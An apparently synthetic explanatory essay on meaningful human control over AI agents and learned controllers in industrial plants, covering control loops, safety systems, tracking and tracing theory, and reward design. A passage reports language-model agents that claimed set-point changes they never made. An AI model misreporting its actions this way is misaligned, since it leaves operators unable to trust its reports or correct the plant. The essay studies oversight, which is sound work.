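# Meaningful human control over autonomous and generative AI in industry

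## How an industrial plant is controlled, and by whom

Meaningful human control requires that people direct an automated system and can rightly answer for what it does, rather than merely being present while it runs. Philosophers usually state it as two conditions, tracking (the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change) and tracing (its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands it). They developed these conditions mostly for weapons and cars. Process plants, factories and utilities met the problem through practice, having divided work between people and automatic equipment for generations. An AI system added to a plant today comes under existing rules about who may change what.

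### The feedback loop

Engineers use the term operational technology for the hardware and software that monitor or move physical equipment, to distinguish it from office computing. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the command to the process. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the cycle repeats.

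A distillation column makes a good example. It separates a liquid mixture by boiling point: steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top cools it back to liquid, part of which flows down the column again. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a small plant in which a reactor feeds a ten-tray column and the two together make about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Eight loops regulate it. One of them holds the temperature at the bottom of the column by adjusting the steam. Once a minute the controller subtracts the measured temperature from the set point to get an error *e*, and computes its output as

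*u* = *b* + *Ke* + *I*

where *b* is the normal output, *K* is a fixed gain (0.0325 per kelvin here) and *I* is a running total that grows for as long as the error lasts. If the bottom is 2 K too cold, the middle term adds 0.065 to the steam command at once. If the error stayed at 2 K, the running total would add as much again over the next nine minutes. Errors of 0.3 K or less count as zero. Apart from limits on the output, that is all the controller does.

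Control loops can handle many disturbances without an operator's attention. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 K warmer, the column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar, because another loop opened the cooling-water valve from about 60% to 69%. But a loop cannot supply its own set point. The simulated plant accepts a bottom temperature anywhere from 345 to 365 K, and somebody needs a reason to prefer one value to another, such as purity, steam costs or a customer's order. Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that a set point inside the permitted range does not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits.

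### The layers above the loop

Higher-level systems monitor the loops, coordinate them and set their targets. Engineers commonly sort these systems with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the equipment up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

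| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that run loops and sequences | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | Early warning of equipment trouble |
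| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians, which store past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and AI agents for business processes |

Level 2 has two kinds of supervisory system. A distributed control system runs a single site such as a refinery. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system covers scattered equipment such as pipelines and pumping stations. Both collect readings from the levels below and send set points down to them.

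According to CISA, language models typically work at the upper levels of the control hierarchy, often on data that the plant has exported, while AI at the lower levels consists mainly of predictive models. A language model that proposes set points is therefore working at a lower level than usual. A bad answer at level 5 spoils a report, and someone may catch the error the following week, but a bad set point moves a valve. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

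### Why protection stands apart

Suppose the pressure sensor on the acetone reactor reads 1.2 bar too low, one of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz inject. The pressure loop is working correctly, but because its input is wrong, it closes the vent and drives the true pressure towards 4.2 bar while the control-room screen shows a normal 3.0. A protective device that shared the sensor would also read 3.0 and do nothing.

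This is the reason for a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a measured limit is crossed. In the simulation, the protective logic takes its own pressure reading from the reactor, and at 4.0 bar it cuts the heating and opens the vent and blowdown valves. Guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the principle of separation to more than sensors. Power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and even personnel can link two systems that look separate on a drawing, so that one fault disables both. NIST notes that designers used to isolate safety systems completely, but that some modern designs let them exchange information with the ordinary control system.

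Vyas and Mercangöz apply the same rule to their AI agents, which cannot change a trip threshold or bypass a protective command. The protective logic can order a valve to open, but the valve will stay shut if it is jammed. The logic also protects the plant largely by shutting parts of it down. In 18 of 20 fault scenarios where nobody intervened, the plant stopped. Many of those faults had a remedy, such as starting a spare pump, that neither the control loops nor the protective logic could apply. In an ordinary plant, a person would apply it.

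### The people

The control-room operator watches the process, moves set points, starts standby equipment and answers alarms. One failed pump can set off several alarms, and acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant. The operator has to work out the cause and act before the protective system does. Where safety depends on an operator's action, HSE guidance assumes that the operator will typically fail one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It allows a failure rate of one in a hundred at best, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These planning figures are for answering alarms and do not automatically apply to judging a machine's suggestion, which is a different task.

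Much of what the operator can do depends on decisions other people made earlier. A control engineer chose which valve controls which measurement, tuned the controllers, and fixed the alarm thresholds and the limits on each set point. A maintenance technician calibrates the sensors, repairs the valves and runs proof tests, which exercise the protective system to find failures that don't show during normal operation. HSE mentions that a technician can accidentally change a digital transmitter's range. Everything that relies on that transmitter, including any AI, then receives a wrong measurement.

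The plant manager sets production targets and decides how many people work a shift. In the acetone plant, for instance, the feed rate is a production target, and none of the eight loops sets it. A manager who wants more tonnes can press an operator to run closer to the limits.

Some equipment vendors, who may never visit the plant, now sell devices with AI built in. CISA advises owners to get contracts that spell out the AI features, to require notice when a vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice, and to keep the ability to turn the features off.

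### What anyone can know in advance

How much these people can answer for depends partly on how well they can foresee what the automation will do. With fixed automation, they can foresee nearly everything. Anyone who has the gain, the set point and the recent readings can calculate the steam controller's next command by hand. They can learn most of the rest from tests on the simulated plant. Vyas and Mercangöz applied step changes to all eight set points and found that the loops settled within 8 to 33 minutes and overshot by at most 20%.

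A learned controller is a function that a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error. Once it is frozen, the same readings usually produce the same command, so it can be as repeatable as the steam loop. Its response to readings unlike those in its training is hard to predict, because nobody can work it out by inspecting the parameters and engineers know the controller's behaviour only from the samples they have tested. Its accuracy can also drift when the plant changes its process. HSE's guidance, which predates language models by many years, classes a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and calls for an assessment of the risks.

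Even repeatability depends on settings with a generative model, which produces new text, code or plans. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers, though users can often reduce that randomness. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found settings at which ten runs of a language model supervising a simulated distillation column gave error scores identical to seven digits. With another model, however, the hosting company's software ignored an instruction to turn off step-by-step reasoning. Repeatability also doesn't make a model's answers predictable, since a slightly reworded shift log might have brought a different answer.

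An AI agent uses such a model to choose a series of actions, each based on the result of the last. In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), language-model agents changed set points on a real air-handling plant in Korea, with a software layer checking every command. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. Fifteen of their 61 commands named a set point that was off limits, but the agents had to learn from refusals which one they were allowed to use. It is more worrying that in at least four runs they reported set-point changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for over three hours while it reported five changes, four of them with confirming readings. Fourteen runs on one plant cannot establish how often agents in general make false reports, but they show that an operator needs some source of information besides the agent's own account.

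### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in control have an early source in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that fire only on a human command, robots that fire under an operator who can override them, and robots that need no human. In a plant, a human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop plays no part while the system acts.

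*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal role of people in AI systems, draws the line more sharply, based on whether the system would still produce decisions without the person. If it would by default, and the person could only have stopped or changed those decisions, that person was on the loop.

By this test, plants have long run with people on the loop or out of it. The steam controller acts without human approval, and so does the trip at 4.0 bar. Adding an approval step to the trip would make the plant more dangerous. These arrangements are tolerable because people who understood the behaviour set it in advance. Having a person in the loop is therefore neither necessary for human control nor sufficient proof of it.

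Current advice for AI is stricter. CISA tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) considered human in the loop today's default. Many expected a move to human on the loop, and one, speaking of the energy industry, would release the human from the loop step by step as confidence in the system grows.

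A human can be "in the loop" or "on the loop" and still have little control. In a review of US weapons policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons as fully autonomous even though a human was technically on the loop, because the supervision was too limited to matter. Similarly, an operator who approves every proposal without reading it is still in the loop by the causal test, because no action proceeds without that approval.

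### A column with an agent

As a hypothetical example, a working plant has a column like the simulated one, with a language-model agent added. The agent reads the sensors, the alarms and the shift log, where each crew leaves notes for the next. Every few minutes it may propose a set-point change, with a sentence or two of reasons. Like Rosenthal's language model, it sits above the ordinary controllers and cannot move any valve directly. It also cannot act on the safety instrumented system. The operator on duty accepts, amends or rejects each proposal, whereas in both simulations only software checked the agent's proposals.

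Suppose that at three in the morning the pressure in a plant's column has risen slowly from 1.00 to 1.10 bar, and the cooling-water valve is almost fully open. The protective system will stop the plant at 1.35 bar. An AI agent proposes cutting the feed by a tenth and cites a note from the day shift about a fouled condenser. The proposal may well be right, but the note may concern a different condenser or may not exist. The operator has other equipment to watch and can accept the proposal by pressing a button. An engineer decided how far the agent may move the feed, a technician last calibrated the pressure sensor, a manager put one person on the night shift, and a vendor updated the model a month ago. What must be true of the operator and these other people for the plant to be under human control?

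## What makes human control meaningful

The operator at the column is in the loop, but pressing a button at three in the morning may give them very little control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced this problem early. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a London organisation that works on weapons policy, called on the British government to regulate weapons that select their own targets and asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026) traces the phrase to that appeal and adds that Article 36 only briefly indicated what it required.

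*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Roff and Moyes wrote for a UN meeting in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the idea still needed a definition, but they listed what helps people control any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user needs accurate information about it, the setting and the outcome sought. Somebody must be able to act in time, and somebody must be accountable.

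"In time" could mean within picoseconds or within days, and the intervention may come from another system. On that reading, even the automatic trip at 1.35 bar is part of the human control of the column. UN negotiators now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood thinks is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

### Guidance control

Roff and Moyes list things that support control but do not define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes a definition from the debate on free will. In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked what makes people responsible for their actions if those actions are caused, like any other event. Their answer was guidance control, which has two parts.

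The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would detect a strong reason to act differently and change the action accordingly. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help and knows he ought to go, but cannot leave the house, fails this condition. The process must also be the person's own, which requires that the person has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result because they chose a random method. A brainwashed person's behaviour responds to reasons but fails this second condition because the reasons are somebody else's.

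Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond the person's brain. When a person acts through a machine, they examine the person and the machine together. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not depend on a special human power that machines lack, so handing part of a decision to a machine does not by itself end anyone's responsibility. However, the person and machine together must meet both of the theory's conditions, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reformulate as tracking and tracing.

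### Tracking

Tracking is the demand that a system's behaviour change with the relevant human reasons. The name comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with an example. A viewer steps away from a Wimbledon final on television. While he is gone, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two men. The viewer comes back, sees Federer about to win, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Federer does go on to win this year's final. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

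Let *P* be the statement that the column's condenser has fouled. The AI agent tracks *P* if two conditionals hold:

- if *P* were false, the agent would not report fouling;
- if *P* were true, the agent would report it.

An agent that reports fouling whenever the shift log mentions it may be right tonight and still fail the first test. One image classifier made the same kind of mistake. It accurately separated photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. An engineer could check for this on a simulated column by leaving the note in the log while the condenser is clean, then fouling the condenser and deleting the note. If the agent's proposal follows the note rather than the condenser's condition, the agent is tracking the log.

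The system must also respond to people's reasons for acting on the facts. Suppose a customer has cancelled an order, so a deeper cut in feed would cost nothing, or the unit downstream will shut down if the feed falls at all. An agent that proposed a cut of a tenth in every case would respond to neither. The column might still meet the condition, since the definition covers the operator, the screens and the equipment as one system. An operator who knows about the downstream unit and has time to think can reject the proposal. If the operator accepts every proposal, the plant fails the condition.

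Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that an imperfect, probabilistic system can be under meaningful human control. How reliable it must be depends on what people use it for. Engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under meaningful human control on a road that has none, and a fence around a factory robot also simplifies its surroundings.

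The condition also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it gives an advantage, gets the behaviour he wanted. He is both in control and culpable. A plant manager who knows the risk and sets up an agent to run a column at its limits controls the column in the same sense.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving many people and machines. They require at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person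 must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Their example from aviation shows how responsibility shifts. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer by default to an automatic collision-avoidance system, though they can override it. A pilot should check before the flight, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to. If he skips the check and then finds that he can't, the failure traces to him. If a designer or mechanic let him down, it may trace to them. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

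Tracing can fail even when everyone behaves decently. Suppose the column's vendor knows its updated model ignores the oldest entries when a shift log grows long, and assumes the customer will watch for it. The operator knows she will have to explain any shutdown, and believes the agent reads the whole log. If the logs at this plant happen to stay short, the agent may respond properly to every reason that arises there. The plant then meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the model and feels answerable for the column.

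The opposite failure can occur without AI. Suppose a plant has no separate protection against overpressure, and the engineer who designed its pressure loop foresaw that the sensor might read too low, judged the risk acceptable and expects to answer for it. When the sensor does fail this way, the loop raises the pressure and endangers everyone on the site. The outcome can be traced to someone who understood the risk, but the loop's behavior does not track anyone's reasons.

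Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing should ensure someone is able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, not just identify someone to blame. A signature on a procedure does not ensure this. They cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon, including whether staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders could do all this just because the rules required it. A plant manager who signs for an AI agent has to consider a comparable list, quite possibly with less training.

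### Whose reasons should a plant track?

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they can be a legislator's or a designer's as well as the operator's. Veluwenkamp (2022) and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, both use a scale that orders these reasons by proximity. For example, a car turns right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave it because she is going home, where she wants to sleep well so that she can do her job properly the next day. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, and distant reasons explain them. The reasons of regulators and society are more distant than the driver's own plans.

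The operator's most immediate reason for acting is to bring down the pressure in the column. The more distant reasons are, in order, her plan to finish the shift without a trip, the manager's target for the week, the firm's interest in profit, and the firm's legal duty to protect its workers and neighbours. These reasons can conflict. Cutting the feed reduces output, but leaving it alone risks a shutdown. The manager could avoid the cut by having the operator control the column by hand all night, but she would then have less attention for her other equipment and be tired by morning.

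The scale of nearer and more distant reasons describes how reasons connect but does not rank them. A rule that the more distant reason prevails in a conflict would work fairly well for cars, since it puts traffic law above a driver's hurry. In a plant, the same rule would put the weekly production target above an operator's worry about a strange noise from a pump.

Veluwenkamp raises a deeper problem about what counts as a reason. A motivating reason is a state of mind, such as a belief combined with a desire. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If the day will be dry, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Writers on meaningful human control had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake,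 because the theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control concern normative reasons. Manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires, but they lack control because those beliefs and desires are no longer connected to normative reasons.

The argument applies well to an industrial plant. Suppose a faulty sensor shows normal pressure and the operator, reassured, asks for more feed. A system that tracks her motives will increase the feed, while one that tracks normative reasons will not, because the true pressure counts against the change. Few engineers would want the first system, but the second is harder to build. A controller can register an instruction, but somebody has to decide in advance which facts outweigh an instruction and how the equipment will detect them. Engineers have already done this for a few dangers, using protective systems that act at a set limit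 regardless of what anyone in the control room wants.

No such device settles how much extra output justifies a given level of operator fatigue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the theory may still disagree about whether a system tracks human reasons, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. A firm's claim that its plant responds to human reasons is therefore uninformative unless the firm specifies whose reasons it means and whose prevail when they conflict. If the production manager's reasons always prevail, the plant may be under human control, but its workers may still have a serious complaint.

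Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory implicitly assumes that reasons belong to particular people, because otherwise tracking could not help decide who is responsible. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think that reasons are the same for everyone. On their view, a neighbour has as much reason as the operator to prevent a toxic release, so a system's response to that reason does not help show which of them is responsible.

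### From conditions to design

Engineers cannot build a system from an instruction like "respond to the relevant moral reasons". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to give them something more definite. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, started from the two conditions and brainstormed four properties of a system, which they illustrated with automated cars and automated hiring. They did not test whether systems with these properties cause fewer harms, so the properties are best read as a reasoned checklist.

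A system should have an explicit moral operating domain. Car makers already state the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the circumstances in which a system ought to act, because a system may be able to do things it shouldn't. A hammer, for example, can injure a person but should only be used to drive nails. The column's agent may be technically able to cut the feed at any hour, but the plant might forbid this during downstream maintenance or when the only operator is away from the desk. The group concedes that these moral boundaries stay blurred and that people must judge when to depart from them.

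People and AI agents should also have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. Without them, a driver may think the car is steering when its software has left the steering to the driver. On the column, a single ambiguous word could cause a similar mismatch. The day shift wrote "the condenser" and meant the one on another column. The agent connected the note with the rising pressure on this column, and the operator assumed the agent had checked which condenser the note meant.

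The property with most bite for a plant concerns the balance of ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from research on human-machine systems, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Suppose a night operator has full authority to reject an AI agent's proposal, but only forty seconds to decide and no independent way to check the condenser. Her ability falls well short of her authority, so by this rule her responsibility has to shrink as well. A bigger "reject" button would not give her the time or information she lacks. The firm could give her more time, add an instrument, or move responsibility to whoever decided to have only one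 operator per night.

Finally, explicit links should connect the AI's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally weighty decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. An investigator should later be able to start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions behind it. For the column, that means recording who set the range for the feed, who approved the vendor's update and who accepted the proposal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more than tracing originally did, because as well as there being someone who understands the system, others must be able to find that person.

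These properties belong to whole systems. Sterz and colleagues looked instead at the individual who does the overseeing. As Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise their argument, an overseer is effective if and only if four things hold:

- causal power: the overseer has the means to intervene;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it;
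- self-control: the overseer is in charge of their own conduct, and not, for example, exhausted or drunk;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

The operator at the column has causal power, since nothing changes until she accepts. Her epistemic access is doubtful as long as she has only the agent's sentence about a log note to go on. The hour at which she is working threatens her self-control. Faas and colleagues give some reason to think that fitting intentions are harder to secure than they seem. They asked specialists to oversee an AI that graded student tests, and many fell back on checking every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. A control room may differ, but the experiment suggests that an employer can weaken good intentions through the design of the task.

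All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. Unlike tracing, they also require someone to be awake and watching. An engineer asleep at home can satisfy tracing for the steam loop but cannot be an effective overseer of tonight's proposal.

### Objections

People who endorse meaningful human control often mean different things by it. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues observe in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that there is no agreement on what it is, and that discussions often fail to say what it is for. Roff and Moyes had already asked whether the control should be over the technology or over the wider situation. In a plant, it could be control over the data used to train a model, the readings the model receives, the commands it may issue, or the decision to install it, and different people control each of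 these.

The purpose of human control determines where the human should go. If the aim is to avoid shutdowns, the firm should put a person wherever a person catches the most errors, and if software catches more, the approval step may be a waste of effort. If the aim is that someone can answer for the result, a named person needs knowledge and authority, even if that slows the work. If the aim is to give workers a say, they need to be involved months before anyone is asked to press an approval button. Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can reply that it may cover several legitimate aims, and Roff and Moyes left it open on purpose, to give negotiators room. That is a fair defence in diplomacy, but a firm that writes the phrase into a plant procedure has no such reason to be vague and should state which aim it has in mind.

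Albrecht and colleagues also argue that meaningful human control is unattainable in some uses. They define it as requiring an operator to take a significant part in each ethically weighty decision and to have the expertise to assess it. They regard such control as the only solution so far to responsibility gaps, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. But firms automate to remove the operator, for speed or safety, and meaningful control would bring the operator back. Underwater vehicles are also physically hard to supervise because water absorbs radio waves, cables have limited reach, and acoustic signals arrive late. If designers require approval for every decision, either the vehicle slows down to wait for signals or the operator starts approving decisions she cannot assess. For low-risk uses, Albrecht and colleagues would rely on extensive testing and stricter governance.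 Where a responsibility gap would be intolerable, they would give up full autonomy and keep the AI as an adviser.

Whether a system is under meaningful human control can depend on the definition used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the claim that someone must take a decision close in time to each action. By their conditions, the steam loop can be under meaningful human control even though it needs nobody's approval, whereas by Albrecht and colleagues' definition it could not be if its commands were ethically weighty. The broader definition fits industrial practice better. Under either definition, requiring approvals faster than a person can judge them slows the plant, makes the approvals meaningless, or both.

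Wood, by contrast, argues that requiring live supervision of each attack is a "ban in disguise", which would also outlaw anti-missile defences that militaries have used for decades. In his view, people can control a weapon that nobody supervises through the limits they set before releasing it, so control depends on who writes the rules the weapon follows. For example, if an anti-tank weapon's sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle, a responsible commander keeps it away from farmland and building sites, or uses it at night when farmers are asleep.

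Wood also thinks that the tracking condition is too demanding. An office thermostat set to 72°F does what its owner wants but responds to no moral reasons. If a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous comes to visit, the thermostat will not adjust. On Wood's view the owner still has meaningful control and has merely forgotten a duty. A natural reply is that the system includes the owner and the office as well as the thermostat, and that it can respond to the visitor because the owner can turn up the heat. Wood anticipates something like this and supposes that the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, after which the whole system cannot respond to new reasons. He would still call it controlled, though carelessly, whereas the tracking condition implies that some control has been lost. The tracking description is more useful for a plant because it gives engineers a reason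 to provide a way of changing the limit, while Wood's only faults whoever set it.

Wood's positive argument is still the best available defence of much ordinary automation. An engineer who limits how far and how fast an agent may move the feed exercises control in his sense, even weeks before the agent acts. The parallel with weapons is weaker because a column can reach a dangerous state through a series of moves that were each permitted, as Vyas and Mercangöz's warning about set points implies. A weapon does its harm in a strike, and limits on time and place can exclude most of the wrong strikes. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning after release, because he considers it crucial that people have ultimate control over the program. A language model can cause the same problem without learning on site if its vendor replaces it overnight. The engineer's limits still apply, but her knowledge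 of how the model behaves within them is out of date.

Calvert reports that Cummings, an engineer, would worry less about controllers and more about certifying machines. Cummings points out that people make mistakes with automation and that machines outperform them at some tasks, so a regulator should certify machines for those tasks. Calvert answers that the certifier is also a human, exercising control from a distance, so certification is part of meaningful human control. This answer is consistent with tracing, but it stretches the concept of human control a long way. If any approval by anyone at any time counts, almost every licensed machine is under human control. The tracing condition limits such claims only if someone checks that the certifier understood the current version of the system as used in the particular plant.

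### Plants and generative models

Nearly everything so far comes from work on weapons, vehicles, hiring or grading, so applying it to a distillation column is an extrapolation. Calvert, for example, reviewed defence, automated driving and healthcare from a shortlist of seven safety-critical fields. He writes that he could have included energy and manufacturing, but he judged the other three more advanced in their treatment of meaningful human control. His judgement was about research on the concept, not about how well factories control their machines.

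Calvert derived nine principles for any autonomous system from the three fields and several neighbouring ideas. Two of them are tracking and tracing. Under the other seven, designers should distinguish people close to the operation from people at a distance, and treat the machine, its users and its regulators as one system. They should use the concept of meaningful human control to evaluate existing systems as well as to design new ones, and involve a broad range of those affected. The roles of human and machine should be clear wherever they share control. Both the people and the technology should improve through experience, training and updates. The system should also have redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe.

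Calvert remarks that redundancy had no place in the existing theory of meaningful human control. Process engineers will find this odd because they have built separate protective systems for generations. But plants with AI have something to learn about software updates, which Calvert treats as a way for distant people to improve control. The column's vendor updated the model, and unless somebody retrained the operator or told the engineer, the update may have improved the agent's performance but undone the tracing.

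Generative models raise a difficulty that the 2018 account did not address. Tracking seems to assume that people have their reasons before the system responds to them. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, points out that people who write or compose with a generative model often find their reasons along the way, as they see a draft, discover what they dislike about it and change direction. Learning that a painter likes blue does not give a system the reason blue belongs in a particular picture. Cao proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which requires that the person's reasons can form and change over time, that the person reflects on them before adopting them, that they alter the course of the work, and that the person remains able to reject the system's default direction. A minimal form of tracing also applies.

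Cao writes about art, but part of the proposal also suits industrial design. An engineer who drafts a control sequence with a language model may well work out what she wants by rejecting three versions of it. The proposal is harder to apply in the control room. Suppose the operator accepts the agent's proposal to cut the feed and, when asked why, says that the condenser has fouled. She has thought about this reason, and the column responded to it, but she got it from the agent's proposal. Since the agent supplied the reason and then acted in line with it, the match between the reason and the action is no evidence that she was in control.

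The operator's reason for acting has to fit the actual condition of the condenser, whereas a painter can adopt a machine's suggestion as her own because no fact will prove her wrong. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the agent's output can give the operator a motivating reason, but only fouling in the right condenser gives her a normative one. To tell them apart, she needs information that does not pass through the agent, from a reading, a colleague or a look at the equipment.

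## How AI systems come to take decisions in a plant

The agent at the column can only propose a cut in feed, and nothing moves until the operator accepts. At Yokkaichi in Japan, a learned controller has moved two valves on a distillation column since early 2022, except during shutdowns, without anyone approving each move. Engineers can also put a language model in the operator's place, have one write the control program, or give a robot its task in ordinary words, and each of these takes a decision away from a different person.

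### What a reward contains

The Yokkaichi controller came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. At each step it receives a description of the plant, such as temperatures, levels and flows, and returns an action, such as a valve opening. The plant, or more often a simulator of it, moves to a new state. A formula called the reward turns the result into a single number. Training looks for the rule that gives the highest expected total

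*J* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *γ*, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The plant's owners may want many things, but their wishes affect the training mainly through this formula.

A fairly typical reward appears in *HOFLON* (2025), which covers a simulated paper machine switching from one grade of paper to another. The controller adjusts four things: the flow of pulp, the flow of filler, the steam pressure and the machine's speed. It has to bring the paper's weight, ash content and moisture to new set points. The reward at each step is

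*r* = *α*[−*e* + exp(−*e*/*σ*²)] + Δ*e* − *λ*|Δ*u*|²

Here *e* is the sum of the three squared errors, so the term in brackets rewards being close to target. Δ*e* is the improvement since the last step. The final term subtracts a penalty for large changes to the four controls. *σ* is 0.1, and a person chooses the weights *α* and *λ*.

As an invented example, suppose *α* is 1 and *e* is now 0.04. A bold move would cut *e* to 0.01 with a |Δ*u*|² of 0.25, and a gentle one would cut it to 0.03 with a |Δ*u*|² of 0.01. The bold move scores higher if *λ* is 1 (0.14 against 0.02), but the gentle one scores higher if *λ* is 2 (0.01 against −0.11). Training weighs whole runs rather than single steps, but the preference can reverse in the same way. Whoever picks *λ* therefore decides how much rough handling of the machine a faster change of grade is worth, and the controller applies that decision thousands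 of times.

Other choices are harder to spot. *HOFLON* scales the three errors before adding them up, and the scaling sets how much excess moisture is equivalent to a given error in weight. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a valve controller on a simulated reactor, uses weights of 1 and 1,000,000. Much of that million may only compensate for units, since an error in concentration can be a very small number, but nobody can tell from the weight alone how much of it reflects a preference. The reward also includes a factor that grows during each run, from about 0.08 halfway through to 1 at the end, so training puts far more emphasis on where the reactor settles than on how it gets there. That suits a reactor that runs for months better than one that restarts every week.

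In reinforcement learning, safety limits usually enter the reward as penalties, so breaking a limit lowers the reward but remains possible. Brandner and Lucia (2025) show in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that this can work badly. They trained 288 controllers to set the inputs of a simulated polymerization reactor directly, with a high penalty for each violation. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the observed states. The better of the two broke them in 1.54%.

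Brandner and Lucia then let the learner adjust only the numbers in a recipe for the reactor. Experts had written the recipe, which included phases, ramps and ordinary temperature controllers. The best controllers of this kind broke no limits in the test batches and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe. Since penalties applied to both groups of controllers, the experts' structure probably explains the difference between them. The structure also gives operators a plan they can read.

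In their tests, the controllers performed about equally well whether they were rewarded for more product, shorter batches, or both. Those aims did not conflict in that reactor, but the choice of reward can matter more where aims do conflict. On a distillation column, steam use and purity often conflict, so the weights in the reward determine the trade-off between them. A production manager and a quality engineer may disagree about what that trade-off should be.

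A fixed reward also limits tracking. A cancelled order, for example, will change nothing unless somebody gave the controller an input that reflects it.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

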